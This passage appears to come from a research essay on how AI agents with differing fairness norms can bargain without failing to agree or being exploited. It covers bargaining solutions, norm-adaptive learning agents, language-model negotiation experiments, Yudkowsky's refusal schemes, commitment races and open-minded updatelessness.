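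Waiting does not solve the problem of hidden fallbacks, however. *Two-person bargaining when the disagreement point is private information* (van Damme and Lang, 2025) shows that when disagreement payoffs are private and payoffs trade off at a constant rate, no procedure that always reaches an efficient outcome can make a party's expected payoff depend on its fallback. The Nash solution depends on fallbacks, so the agents need some way to prove their fallbacks whether they plan or wait.

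Agents that can't agree on probabilities could compare worst cases instead. Bossert and Peters assume that each party judges a rule by the smallest gain it might receive, given the possible disagreement points. They find that no alternative can raise every party's smallest gain if and only if the rule is efficient and a change in the disagreement point never raises one party's gain while lowering another's. The egalitarian solution is such a rule where it is efficient. Sufficiently cautious agents therefore have a rule they can apply later without loss, but to use it they again have to compare their payoffs.

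### Planning for some cases and using a rule for the rest

The agents could combine the two approaches by planning for the cases they foresee and applying a bargaining solution to any others. *Cooperative games with uncertainty* (Grabisch and Lorenzini, 2026), a survey of groups that share uncertain gains, describes a similar two-step scheme that Abraham Charnes and Daniel Granot developed in the 1970s. The group first promises payoffs that it has a good chance of being able to deliver. If it can't deliver them, it adjusts them afterwards, most simply by keeping them in the same ratio. For example, if A and B were promised 60 and 40 units but only 80 were available, they would get 48 and 32.

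A later model in the survey divides the expected amount and the risk separately. A cautious B could keep its 40 units while A absorbed the whole shortfall and also ended up with 40. Both schemes deal with surprises about how much there is to divide, but they help less with surprises about what the units are worth. For those, the agents would still need a rule such as the Nash solution.

A hybrid can recover part of the loss from waiting, but only if the agents' relative needs differ across the cases they foresee. Suppose there are four equally likely cases, two like the first case in the original example and two like the second. If the agents foresee one of each, plan for those and apply the Nash solution to the others, A's expected payoff is 125 and B's is 50. The hybrid recovers 25 of the 50 that A would lose by waiting. If both foreseen cases are of the first kind, the agents have nothing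 to trade and recover nothing.

The agents can also avoid trades that are just bets by adopting a plan only if both would do better than by waiting under either agent's probabilities. In the original example, suppose one agent thinks the second case has a 40% chance and the other thinks 60%. A plan that gives B all 100 units in the first case and A 80 units in the second passes this test. At 60%, A averages 144 instead of the 110 it would average by waiting, and B averages 52 instead of 50. At 40%, A averages 96 instead of 90, and B averages 68 instead of 50.

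Some plan will pass if the agents' odds differ by less than a factor of three, because A values a unit three times as much in the second case. If one agent says 10% and the other 90%, their odds differ by a factor of 81, and they should wait. So a hybrid can recover much of the loss if the agents' needs differ more than their beliefs do and they can verify which case has arisen.

The agents could avoid the whole loss in the original example, without listing cases, by adopting a rule that counts B's payoff double and maximises the total in each case. B would then get everything in the first case and A would get everything in the second, as in the full plan. But if the units turned out to be worth 3 to A in every case, B would never get any. The Nash solution would give B 50 units every time, so it is a safer rule for cases nobody has foreseen.

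Clifton's proposal allows a hybrid. When the agents meet, their shared world-model can include the probabilities of future events, and they can apply their bargaining solution to plans for those events. They can't recover the gain from trading across uncertainties that were resolved before they met. By then, each agent knows whether it was lucky, and a lucky agent has no reason to accept less than the rule now gives it.

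## How many bargaining solutions should an agent accept?

In the 100-unit example, A and B get nothing if A accepts only the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution (71.4 units for A) and B accepts only the Nash solution (60 units for A). Either agent could prevent this by accepting both solutions. But if B knows that A accepts both, B has an incentive to accept only the Nash solution.

Suppose two flexible agents toss a coin to choose between the solutions. The table shows the average number of units each agent gets, with A's first.

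| | B accepts only Nash | B accepts both |
|---|---|---|
| A accepts only Kalai–Smorodinsky | 0, 0 | 71.4, 28.6 |
| A accepts both | 60, 40 | 65.7, 34.3 |

This is Chicken again, with insisting on one solution in place of going straight.

A gains 5.7 units by insisting if B is flexible, but loses 60 if B insists too. So A should insist only if it thinks the chance that B will insist is below about 9%. For B, the threshold is about 17%. Flexibility is usually better here because the two solutions are close together and the agents lose everything if they fail to agree. Insisting becomes more attractive when the solutions are further apart or the agents would lose less by failing to agree.

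### Three fair answers to one game

Stastny and colleagues studied this trade-off in 2021 with agents that learn by trial and error. One of their games is an asymmetric version of Bach or Stravinsky, in which two people want to go to a concert together but prefer different composers.

| | Second player chooses Bach | Second player chooses Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| First player chooses Bach | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
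| First player chooses Stravinsky | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A utilitarian would choose Bach, because the total payoff is 5 instead of 4. An egalitarian would choose Stravinsky, because the worse-off player gets 2 instead of 1. The Nash solution recommends neither. The product of the payoffs is 4 at both concerts, but if the players let a shared coin toss decide, they average 3 and 1.5, which gives a product of 4.5. (The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution also recommends the coin toss, since it gives each player three quarters of the most they could get.)

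Stastny and colleagues express each principle as a welfare function, a formula that scores outcomes so that an agent can aim for the highest score. They use the term "normative disagreement" for a clash between agents trained on inconsistent welfare functions. In the concert example, one agent goes to hear Bach and the other goes to hear Stravinsky.

### Agents that trained apart

The study used two learning algorithms. In the first, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), each agent takes into account how its behaviour will change what the other agent learns. LOLA does not take a welfare function as an input. The second, which Stastny and colleagues call amTFT(w), is a form of tit-for-tat. The agent learns a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen welfare function w, and a punishment policy that minimises the other player's payoff. It cooperates until it detects that the other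 player has deviated, then punishes for a while.

The researchers compared self-play, in which agents play the partners they trained with, and cross-play, in which they meet agents from a separate training run. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma and the Coin Game, where it is clear what counts as cooperation, agents generally cooperated in cross-play too. In two bargaining problems, the repeated version of the concert game and a modified Coin Game, performance fell slightly in cross-play between agents with the same welfare function and sharply between agents with different ones.

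Developers can create normative disagreement by accident. In the concert game, LOLA agents from different training runs settled on different efficient outcomes and then failed to coordinate with each other, although nobody had told them what to value.

In the modified Coin Game, agents using amTFT(w) also sometimes mistook a different idea of fairness for cheating and punished it, much as Kokotajlo's two AGIs did.

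Stastny and colleagues then built a more flexible version, amTFT(𝒲), which accepts a set of welfare functions, 𝒲, instead of one. The agent starts with one function from the set. If it detects that the other player is following a different welfare function, it picks again from its own set. It punishes only behaviour it classifies as real defection. They call a policy that can switch between norms like this "norm-adaptive".

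In the concert game, amTFT(𝒲) agents failed to coordinate only when their sets had no welfare function in common. But finding the shared function takes time. If an agent picks at random from ten welfare functions and its counterpart accepts only one of them, it will make nine wrong picks on average before it finds the match. Stastny and colleagues suggest giving a higher probability to the functions that the counterpart is most likely to use.

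The modified Coin Game is harder. Two coins appear on a grid at a time. The players can collect one only by moving onto it together, while the other is for one player alone. Always collecting the shared coin gives the highest total but benefits one player more. Under a welfare function that penalises inequality, the other player can sometimes take a solo coin. The table gives the cross-play scores, where 0 means complete failure and 1 means the best possible result under at least one of the two welfare functions.

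| One player accepts | Other accepts only utilitarian | Other accepts only inequality-averse | Other accepts either |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only utilitarian | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Only inequality-averse | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Either | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

When the agents disagreed, the score was 0.12 or 0.92 depending on which player had which welfare function. This is probably because disagreement does little harm when each player asks for less than the other would allow. If the disadvantaged player is the utilitarian, it never takes the solo coins that its partner would have let it take. If the welfare functions are swapped, the disadvantaged player takes those coins and its partner punishes it. Making the second player flexible raised the score of 0.12 to 0.69.

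These were small networks playing simple games, and the researchers wrote the list of welfare functions and the switching procedure by hand. The players also knew each other's payoffs. Agents with different world-models would find it harder to tell an honest disagreement from cheating.

### The price of flexibility

A flexible agent ends up with whatever an inflexible one demands. If the first player in the concert game accepts either concert and the second accepts only Stravinsky, they go to Stravinsky every time, and the first player gets 2 per round instead of the 4 it would get at the other concert.

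Stastny and colleagues observe that replacing an agent that accepts one welfare function with a flexible agent that accepts several leaves neither player worse off, which is true if the counterpart accepts only one. But if the counterpart is flexible, the first player gets 4 by insisting on Bach and averages only 3 if it is flexible too. With these payoffs, either player should insist if it thinks there is less than a one in three chance that the other will. If each insisted exactly a third of the time, neither could gain by changing its policy, and they would fail to coordinate in one encounter out of nine.

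A cleverer switching procedure wouldn't remove the trade-off. Suppose the first player's policy upholds the Bach equilibrium and the second player's policy upholds the Stravinsky equilibrium. The first player can't get more than 2 per round against the second player's policy, or going along with Stravinsky wouldn't be its best reply. Likewise, the second player can't get more than 1 against the first player's policy. So when each insists on its favourite, they get at most 2 and 1. If the second player could get more than 1 by insisting on Stravinsky, it would have a reason to insist, and the first player's policy would be exploitable.

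With some coordination, the players could reach payoffs of 2 and 1 by going to Bach together in a third of the rounds, to Stravinsky together in another third, and to different concerts in the rest. Stastny and colleagues prove that policies supporting two different outcomes can do far worse if each punishes the other player forever after any deviation.

### Language models with different ideas of fairness

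Experiments with language models have mostly varied how selfish the agents are, rather than which fair rule they follow. The closest match to the concert game in the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) is a 2025 study by Akata and colleagues. In that study, GPT-4, now an old model, chose its own favourite option in every round of Bach or Stravinsky. People usually learn to take turns, which in the asymmetric version would give the same average payoffs as the coin toss.

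In *Sharing the Road*, Zhou, Chen and Li (2026) had two agents based on Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, negotiate over road space. One represented autonomous vehicles and the other human drivers. They had up to five rounds to name shares that added up to no more than the whole road, and any space that neither claimed went unused. If they failed, each got a share in proportion to its number of vehicles, but the delay reduced the share's value by about a third. The researchers told each agent either to get as much road as possible or to seek a fair division.

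| Agents told to be fair | Negotiations that reached agreement |
|---|---|
| Neither | 31.85% |
| Human drivers' agent only | 54.81% |
| Autonomous vehicles' agent only | 83.70% |
| Both | 99.26% |

Two fair agents almost always agreed, but they often left some of the road unclaimed. Only 72.59% of their negotiations met the researchers' standard for using nearly all of it. When two aggressive agents agreed, they met that standard 97.67% of the time. The fair agents' unclaimed road resembles the 11.4 units that go to nobody when A asks for its Nash share and B asks for its Kalai–Smorodinsky share.

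The gap between the two middle rows looks like a real disagreement about fairness. The researchers briefed the agents on traffic flow and safety, and the "fair" agent for human drivers used this to argue that its drivers needed extra room for slow reactions and safety buffers. The briefing made agreement harder because it gave the agent better reasons for a larger claim. Without it, agreement in that condition rose from 54.81% to 70.37%.

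An obvious fair division did not help the aggressive agents. They reached agreement 6.67% of the time when the two groups had equal numbers of vehicles, which made 50–50 stand out, compared with 35% when the numbers were unequal. These exact rates may not carry over to other agents, because Gemma 3 12B is far weaker than the leading models of late 2026 and each combination of conditions had only three trials.

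*Understanding LLM-Based Bargaining of Driving Agents in Mixed-Autonomy Traffic* (Zhou, Chen and Li, 2026) reports an experiment with the same design. In all 330 failed negotiations, at least one agent raised its demand after the other had pressed or dismissed it, compared with only 2.7% of the 750 agreements. This is what one would expect if agents treat a rival claim as something to punish, though it doesn't show that escalation caused the failures.

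In *Beyond Arrow's Impossibility* (Chaki, Gourru and Velcin, 2026), one agent received documents on an ethical framework such as utilitarianism or egalitarianism. It then debated with an agent that had no framework, or with one that favoured certain demographic groups over medical need, about how to allocate hospital beds, ventilators and nursing hours. After three rounds, the result could satisfy standards of fairness that neither agent's own allocation had met. However, the agents had little reason to hold out, because each submitted its own final allocation and they lost nothing by disagreeing. They also didn't consistently follow their assigned frameworks, so a counterpart that had prepared for a utilitarian might face an agent that behaved differently.

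*GT-HarmBench* (2026) tested language models on scenarios built around simple games, including Chicken and Bach or Stravinsky. Scores were about six percentage points lower when different models played each other than when each played itself, and most of that loss fell on the most cooperative models. But the same outcome was best under utilitarian, egalitarian and Nash welfare in 90% of the scenarios, so the benchmark provides little evidence about what happens when these criteria conflict.

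Current models don't reliably find a middle course between refusing everything and accepting everything. In *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025), language models negotiated conservatively and accepted most offers, which would make them easy for a hard bargainer to exploit. *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (2026) tested twelve models on a fixed series of offers in the ultimatum game. Two rejected almost everything, although they would always have gained by accepting. Another accepted everything, even 10 points when it would have got 40 by refusing. Only one model set its minimum acceptable offer where the payoffs implied it should.

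### Refusing just often enough

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, has proposed a way to bargain with agents that have a different idea of fairness without rewarding them for that difference. The article *ultimatum game* illustrates the idea with an example of dividing $10.

Suppose the responder thinks $5 each is fair, but the proposer demands $6 and offers $4. If the responder always accepts, proposers will learn to demand $6. If it always refuses, both get nothing whenever a proposer honestly believes it deserves a little more. Yudkowsky suggests accepting slightly less than five times out of six. At an acceptance rate of 83%, the proposer expects 0.83 × $6, or $4.98, which is less than it would get by demanding $5. The responder expects 0.83 × $4, or $3.32.

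The harder the demand, the more often the responder must refuse it. The table shows the acceptance rates at which the proposer breaks even. The responder would accept slightly less often than this.

| Proposer demands | Responder accepts | Proposer expects | Responder expects |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83.3% | $5.00 | $3.33 |
| $7 | 71.4% | $5.00 | $2.14 |
| $8 | 62.5% | $5.00 | $1.25 |
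| $9 | 55.6% | $5.00 | $0.56 |

The proposer never gains by asking for more than $5, but it loses almost nothing by doing so. The responder bears nearly all of the loss, which is $1.67 when the proposer demands $6 and $4.44 when it demands $9.

According to *ultimatum game*, Yudkowsky made the suggestion in response to Stuart Armstrong's proof that no bargaining solution can always be efficient without giving agents an incentive to lie about their payoffs. Yudkowsky wanted to waste as little as possible while keeping the incentives stable.

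However, refusing low offers only just often enough to make them unprofitable leaves little margin for error. Suppose most responders accept $3 70% of the time, so a proposer who demands $7 expects $4.90, slightly less than the $5 from an even split. If more than one responder in 14 is soft and accepts 90% of the time, the demand becomes profitable and the proposer will make it to everyone. If the other responders accepted only 60% of the time, the demand would stay unprofitable until about 38% of responders were soft, but those stricter responders would lose more in honest disagreements. An agent's best policy therefore depends partly on how flexible other agents are.

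### Accepting less without a gamble

Agents that can make counteroffers don't have to risk losing everything. In *Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation*, Yudkowsky describes a version where an agent may accept less than it considers its fair share, but only if the other party also gets less than the agent considers fair for that party.

In Yudkowsky's example, two agents play four rounds of a Prisoner's Dilemma. They get 12 each if they always cooperate and 8 each if they always defect. The first agent thinks 12 each is fair, while the second thinks the first should get 11 and the second 13. The first agent refuses that split, but it can safely accept 10 for itself and 11 for the second. The second agent would have got 12 by accepting the first agent's idea of fairness, so it has gained nothing by disagreeing. Both still do better than if they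 had always defected.

Each agent can prepare a series of such offers, starting with the outcome it considers fair and getting worse for both parties. In the 100-unit example, suppose that for every 20 units A gives up from its fair share of 71.4, it also lowers B's share of 28.6 by one. B does the same, starting from 60 units for A and 40 for itself. Their offers meet when A gets 59.4 units and B gets 28.0, leaving 12.6 unused. If A could only accept or refuse B's demand for 40 units, it would have to refuse more than a quarter of the time to make the demand unprofitable, and would average less than 43 units.

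In a comment under Yudkowsky's post, Armstrong proposed removing the penalty, so that each agent gets exactly what the other considers its fair share. That would give A 60 units and B 28.6. In the concert game, it would give the players 2 and 1, the limit that Stastny and colleagues derived. One reply pointed out that without a penalty, an agent has no reason to prefer a reasonable claim to an unreasonable one, so a slightly spiteful agent might make an unreasonable claim, though even a tiny penalty would correct this.

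*Cooperative Oracles* (2017) generalises Yudkowsky's idea to any number of players. Each player has a set of outcomes in which it does not consider itself exploited, and the players choose an efficient point from the outcomes common to all the sets. Such an outcome is guaranteed to exist only if each player has some acceptable response to anything the others might do. An agent that accepts only one outcome fails this condition.

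In one of its examples, two players would get 1 each by always cooperating and 0 each by always defecting. Each thinks it should be allowed to defect 10% of the time while the other always cooperates, which would give it 1.1 and the other 0.8. If a player gets less than 1.1, it insists that the other's payoff fall below 0.8 by a tenth of the shortfall. Because each asks for 10% more than an equal share, both end up with about 0.77, which is 23% less than they would get by always cooperating, but they avoid a complete breakdown.

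### When the other side uses the same logic

DiGiovanni examines these proposals in *Responses to apparent rationalist confusions about game / decision theory* (2023). The simplest is to commit to a fair demand and reject unfair ones in proportion to how unfair they are. DiGiovanni argues that this policy solves the problem only if nearly all capable agents adopt it, or if the other party chooses its demand in response to yours.

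Neither condition is certain to hold. Agents could share a theory of rational choice and still model a negotiation differently. They may also have learned from different counterparts, and the best way to bargain depends on the counterpart. As for the second condition, an agent that commits to rejecting unfair demands deliberately avoids adapting to its counterpart, which could otherwise exploit it. The counterpart may avoid adapting for the same reason, in which case refusals don't influence its demand and only destroy value.

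The other side can also use Yudkowsky's method to defend a different idea of fairness. Suppose a hard agent thinks it deserves $6 of the $10. When another agent offers it $5, the hard agent accepts with a probability slightly below 80%, so the proposer expects slightly less than $4. The proposer does better by offering $6 and keeping $4 for certain. From the hard agent's point of view, this policy resists exploitation just as Yudkowsky's does.

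If neither agent adapts, both earn less than the $5 each that two agents with the same idea of fairness would average. When the hard agent proposes, it averages about $5 and the other agent about $3.33. When it responds, each averages about $4. Over both roles, the hard agent averages $4.50 and the other $3.67. Yudkowsky's policy makes the hard agent's demand unprofitable, but the agent that follows the policy loses more than the hard agent does.

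Suppose a robot's code makes it reject anything below $9. Yudkowsky argues that giving in to such robots would be worse in the long run, because other agents would turn themselves into robots of the same kind. If somebody designed the robot to reject lower offers, *ultimatum game* recommends offering it $9 with a probability of at most 55%, so that it averages no more than $4.95. Yudkowsky thinks that rational agents who understand each other's reasoning might coordinate in some elegant and stable way, as they can in the Prisoner's Dilemma.

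This is a good reason not to reward hard demands, but it doesn't show that agents will agree on which demands are hard. An even split stands out when two agents divide $10, but it is less clear what would stand out when A and B divide the 100 units. The hard agent could call the other agent the unreasonable robot. *ultimatum game* acknowledges that nobody has formally derived the proposed equilibrium.

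DiGiovanni doesn't expect hard demands to be the norm, since more agents will accept fair ones, and thinks smart agents will probably avoid catastrophic conflict overall. But DiGiovanni objects to treating this as guaranteed, because an agent with unusual values might care so little about the harm from conflict that a hard demand is worth the risk.

DiGiovanni also points out that an agent may not want to agree to the series of counteroffers, even though neither agent gains by making harder demands once both have agreed to it. Suppose B is confident that without the procedure, A would accept 60 units rather than risk getting nothing, which would leave B with its full 40. With the procedure, A can hold out for 71.4 units at little risk, because the worst it can expect is 59.4. B would then get only 28.0 or 28.6 units, so it refuses to take part.

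A could try to persuade B by committing not to demand more than it would have demanded without the procedure. But B would have to verify what A would have done in a negotiation that never took place, which is probably harder than verifying an ordinary commitment.

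## What if the other agent proposes a protocol nobody foresaw?

An agent can only list the bargaining solutions it has thought of. Suppose A accepts both the Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky solutions in the 100-unit example, but B has committed to the discrete Raiffa solution, which A has never heard of. The Raiffa solution gives A 67.5 units and B 32.5. This falls between the divisions given by the two solutions A accepts, so A would probably have added it to the list if it had known about it. But if A has committed to accept only what is on the list, both agents get nothing.

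Clifton raised this worry about the original proposal and hoped that a flexible enough test for acceptable protocols would deal with it. The test has to handle ideas the agent hasn't thought of when it commits, without letting other agents use new ideas to extract concessions.

### Uncertainty and unawareness

An agent is uncertain about a possibility if it has considered that possibility but doesn't know whether it is true, and unaware of a possibility if it has never considered it. Awareness growth means conceiving of a new possibility, as opposed to changing the probability of a familiar one.

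The standard way to learn from evidence is conditioning, in which the agent discards the possibilities that the evidence rules out and scales up the probabilities of the rest. Suppose A thinks there is a 60% chance that B will use the Nash solution and a 40% chance that it will use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. Those add up to 100%, so conditioning can never give the Raiffa solution any probability. When B announces the Raiffa solution, it rules out both possibilities A had considered, leaving no probabilities to scale up.

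A could set aside some probability for "something I haven't thought of". Halpern and Piermont (2020), in *Dynamic Awareness*, similarly model agents that use "shadow propositions" as placeholders for ideas they cannot yet describe. When an agent discovers a new idea, it matches it to one of these placeholders. Setting aside this probability could make A more careful about its commitments. But a placeholder covers both the Raiffa solution and an outrageous demand, so A must still decide what to do when it learns which one it is facing.

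Halpern and Piermont point out that telling someone something can expand their awareness as well as inform them. B's announcement does both, because it gives A a new idea and reveals what B wants.

### Open-minded updatelessness

An updateless agent chooses the policy that is best according to its prior and sticks to it, even when later evidence makes a different action look better. This makes it hard to bully, because a threat is more evidence and doesn't change its policy. Agents in a commitment race therefore have a reason to become updateless early, when they may be unaware of a great deal.

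*Open-minded updatelessness* (Macé, Clifton and Kollin, 2023) compares two ways for such an agent to handle awareness growth. A closed-minded agent ignores it and keeps to its plan. This can leave the agent with no guidance, for example if it discovers a rule that makes the planned action impossible. An open-minded agent works out what prior it should have had at the outset, given everything it can now conceive of. It then follows the plan it should have committed to under that prior, as far as its past actions still allow.

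They illustrate this with a version of Chicken in which Alice plays against a predictor. The predictor moves first but foresees Alice's policy perfectly. A normal predictor makes its best reply to that policy. A "crazy" predictor goes straight whatever Alice's policy is. It may still be rational, since it might have committed to going straight because of a fairness principle Alice has never considered.

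Alice would go straight if she saw the predictor swerve, so all that matters is what she does if it goes straight. The table gives her payoffs.

| Alice's policy if the predictor goes straight | Against a normal predictor | Against a crazy predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Go straight too | 0 (it foresees this and swerves) | −10 (they crash) |
| Swerve | −1 (it foresees this and goes straight) | −1 |

If p is the probability that the predictor is crazy, going straight gives Alice an average of −10p and swerving gives her −1. She should therefore plan to swerve if p is greater than 1/10.

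Now suppose Alice has never thought of crazy predictors. She commits to going straight and expects the predictor to swerve, but it goes straight too. It occurs to her only then that the predictor might be crazy.

A closed-minded Alice goes straight and crashes. An open-minded Alice asks what probability she should have given to crazy predictors at the start. If it's 50%, her plan to go straight was worth −5 on average, which is worse than the −1 she gets by swerving, so she swerves. If it's 5%, the plan was worth −0.5, so she goes straight even though she can see that she will crash, because the same policy would have made a normal predictor swerve and she thinks most predictors are normal. She has revised her prior to include a new hypothesis, but she hasn't conditioned on the predictor's move.

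### Going straight on purpose

A normal predictor can exploit this. If it foresees that Alice will give crazy predictors a probability above 1/10 once she thinks of them, it knows she will swerve, so it goes straight. Alice then gets −1 instead of the 0 that a closed-minded Alice would have got from the same predictor.

Macé and colleagues define two open-minded policies. The first always follows the best plan under the revised prior. The second does the same unless revising the plan would make the agent exploitable, in which case it keeps a plan that was acceptable before the agent's awareness grew. No policy can always be both optimal under the revised prior and unexploitable. In this game, whenever Alice's revised probability is above 1/10, the only optimal policy is to swerve and the only unexploitable one is to go straight.

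Macé and colleagues prefer the first version. If Alice's revised probability is 50%, swerving lowers her payoff by 1 when the predictor is normal but raises it by 9 when the predictor is crazy. If she endorses that probability, she should accept that a normal predictor will sometimes exploit her.

Kokotajlo was not convinced that this solves the commitment race. A bully could threaten an open-minded agent with something it had never imagined. The agent wouldn't update on the threat, but its awareness would grow and it would give in anyway. A coauthor of the post replied that Alice would have wanted to swerve if she had known about crazy predictors from the start, so she is no worse off than a fully aware agent. Kokotajlo answered that the same is true of any victim who gives in to threats, but found it plausible that open-mindedness helps somewhat.

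The reply is right as long as the share of crazy predictors is fixed. But if many agents swerve when they meet something crazy, others have an incentive to become crazy, as with the robots that Yudkowsky warned about. Alice would then need to account for how her policy affects which kinds of predictor exist, which this simple model leaves out.

### Why let the prior change?

*In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (Demski, 2024) argues for an open-minded version of updateless decision theory (UDT) without relying on Chicken. The argument starts with a reliable predictor called Omega, which has tossed a coin that landed tails and now asks you for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given you $10,000, provided it predicted that you would pay on tails. An updateless agent pays, because before the toss this policy was worth $4,950 on average.

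Suppose Omega comes back every week and makes the same offer based on the same toss. The updateless agent keeps paying because its prior still gives heads a 50% chance. After 100 weeks, it has spent $10,000 for the sake of an outcome it knows didn't happen.

Agents need broad priors to learn about an unfamiliar world, but broad priors make the problem worse. Demski imagines an agent whose prior gave it a 50% chance of ending up in a world of lizards that reward agents for updating. If the reward is large enough, the agent will refuse Omega's offer on Earth to please lizards it now knows it will never meet. A silly hypothesis in an agent's prior about its bargaining counterparts could distort its demands in the same way.

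Demski then supposes that we have to give a powerful AI our own prior but can't tell which of two candidates is ours. We would want the AI to find out which one is right and use it, instead of treating both as equally good forever. Demski thinks we are in the same position as that AI, because we are still learning which prior is correct.

A commenter on the essay objected that there is no general way to separate safe updates from unsafe ones, because other agents might punish us for updating on anything, including our view of which prior to endorse. Demski accepted that a general solution might be impossible but thought an agent could get some of the benefits of both approaches. For example, suppose you have $500 and Omega makes you five offers that all depend on one coin toss. If you maximise the product of your final wealth on heads and on tails, as the Nash bargaining solution does, you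 pay twice and then stop.

*Geometric UDT* (Demski, 2025) turns this into a concrete proposal. The agent treats its hypotheses as parties to a bargain. The disagreement point is what each hypothesis would get if the agent simply updated on the evidence, and the agent picks the policy that maximises the product of their gains over that point. This prevents the agent from sacrificing one hypothesis entirely to another. It doesn't work well if two hypotheses are exactly opposed, so that each can gain only if the other loses.

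The proposal would not protect Alice. If she simply updated, she would swerve and get −1 from either kind of predictor. Going straight would help her against a normal predictor but leave her worse off against a crazy one, so no bargain between the two hypotheses could improve on swerving for both. If the bargain covered only this game, she would swerve even if she thought only one predictor in a thousand was crazy. She could go straight only if the bargain also covered something else.

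Another objection is that an agent that updates has an incentive to rewrite itself into one that doesn't. Demski replied in 2024 that nobody had proved that updateless agents would keep their own design either. That reply is now weaker, because *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches basic results of that kind for several versions of UDT.

### Which prior should the agent go back to?

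To follow an open-minded policy, A has to work out what it should have believed before it met B. It must keep the idea of the Raiffa solution but set aside the fact that B uses it. There may be no good way to say how common A would have thought agents that use the Raiffa solution were if it had known about the solution but never met one of them.

Kokotajlo found the idea of a reconstructed prior "fishy". It assumes that an agent can cleanly separate what it observes from what it works out by reasoning, then discard the first and keep the second. Even if that is possible, agents might still race to make commitments based on what they have worked out so far. One of the authors replied that every theory that needs a prior over logical facts has this difficulty. That is fair, but a bargaining commitment based on open-minded updatelessness would still have the same difficulty.

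Reverse Bayesianism, which the economists Karni and Vierø introduced in 2013, is a proposed rule for part of the problem. When an agent becomes aware of new possibilities, the rule keeps the relative probabilities of the old ones unchanged. *Unforeseen Evidence* (2019) gives the formula as π₁(E)/π₁(F) = π₀(E)/π₀(F), where E and F are any two events the agent could already conceive of, π₀ gives its old probabilities and π₁ its new ones. If A decides that the Raiffa solution should have had a 20% chance, the Nash solution falls from 60% to 48% and the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution from 40% to 32%, which keeps their ratio at three to two.

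The rule doesn't determine the 20%, and it doesn't help in the Chicken example. Alice knew of only one kind of predictor, so she has no ratio to preserve, and any probability of a crazy predictor is consistent with the rule. Whether she swerves depends only on whether that probability is above 1/10.

Steele and Stefánsson (2021), in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*, argue that the rule isn't a general requirement of rationality, because a new idea can affect how likely the old possibilities are relative to each other. Suppose it occurs to A for the first time that there might be a standards body for AI bargaining, and that any such body would make everyone use the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution. If A thinks there is a 50% chance that the body exists, the probability that B uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution rises from 40% to 70%, and the probability that B uses the Nash solution falls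 from 60% to 30%. The ratio of Nash to Kalai–Smorodinsky has changed from 3:2 to 3:7, even though A hasn't learned whether the body exists.

A defender could say that A's old beliefs were about a world without a standards body, where the ratio is still three to two. Roussos (2024), in *Awareness revision and belief extension*, responds to similar counterexamples from Anna Mahtani by splitting awareness growth into two stages. The agent first revises its set of possibilities, then extends its beliefs to the new set. A rule such as reverse Bayesianism applies only to the second stage. This may save the rule, but A would still have to decide what its old beliefs were about. Steele and Stefánsson argue that awareness growth blurs the boundary between old and new commitments, so there may be no general way to change beliefs as little as possible.

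Schipper (2025) shows that an agent that is even slightly unsure of its prior may not appear to follow the rule, because a new idea can lead it to switch to a different prior. In a negotiation, a small surprise could then greatly change what the agent will accept.

The agents could agree beforehand on a method for setting priors, but two agents with different methods could hear the same proposal and still disagree about what they should have committed to. This is the prior selection problem again, and B now has some influence over when it arises.

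### A module that listens to reasons

Clifton's "deliberation module" is a less formal way to stay open to new ideas. A would commit to using the protocol unless B gave reasons that passed a trusted process for generating and scrutinising arguments. In the opening example, B could point out that the Raiffa division falls between two that A already accepts. If that argument passed, A would get 67.5 units instead of nothing. Clifton offered the idea tentatively and did not know how to build such a module.

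In Clifton's version, B supplies the reasons, so it can choose what A hears about. If B expects A to insist on the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, it gains 3.9 units by telling A about the Raiffa solution. If B expects to get the Nash solution, mentioning the Raiffa solution would lose it 7.5 units, so it says nothing. A will therefore hear about new protocols mainly when they favour B, and may lose out even if all of B's arguments are sound. To counter this, the module should look for its own alternatives whenever B suggests one.

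Perhaps A should be able to consult the module too. But if A can do so whenever it dislikes the protocol's result, the commitment hardly binds A. The module would have to apply the same standard to both agents' arguments, and B would need to be able to check that it does.

Kokotajlo liked the idea but added that the module must not itself be "a coward or bully". It should reason about focal points and universal principles instead of calculating which action has the best expected outcome. Suppose both agents can use all 100 units and B has irrevocably committed to demanding 90. A module that considers only consequences will accept, because 10 units are better than none. B can foresee this, so it has an incentive to make the commitment.

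The Center on Long-Term Risk describes the same problem in its April 2026 research agenda. An AI could demand 60% of a resource but promise to back down if the other side has made an incompatible commitment. Others could exploit this escape clause by making high demands, so the AI might make its demand unconditional instead. A module that treats "I have already committed" as a good reason is the same kind of escape clause.

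In *The Commitment Races problem*, Kokotajlo describes a board game in which a friend announced that he was committed to making Kokotajlo lose if Kokotajlo made a certain move. Kokotajlo did not give in. The announcement gave him an incentive to comply, but it wasn't an argument that the move was unfair.

Appealing to principles doesn't remove the danger, because there are so many principles to choose from. In the original 100-unit example, B can defend giving A any amount between 60 and 71.4 units by citing some respectable bargaining solution. If the module accepts every principled argument, B can choose one that gives A the bottom of that range. The module would have to check whether B's principle is better than the others, or at least whether B would have proposed it with the roles reversed. B might be able to show the latter by proving that it adopted the principle before it knew its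 own cap.

A module that meets Kokotajlo's condition may also differ from the open-minded policy that Macé and colleagues prefer. If the module never gives way to a bare commitment, Alice crashes into every crazy predictor, but if it gives way when the chance of a crazy predictor is above 1/10, a normal predictor can exploit it.

Alice could do better if she could read the predictor's code. A normal predictor's move depends on her policy and a crazy one's doesn't, so she could swerve only for the crazy ones. But a normal predictor could then rewrite itself to always go straight. The module would need to determine why the predictor is committed, especially whether it committed to make agents like Alice swerve. Kokotajlo's cowards give in because they disregard how such commitments came about.

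### Can the other agent manipulate the module?

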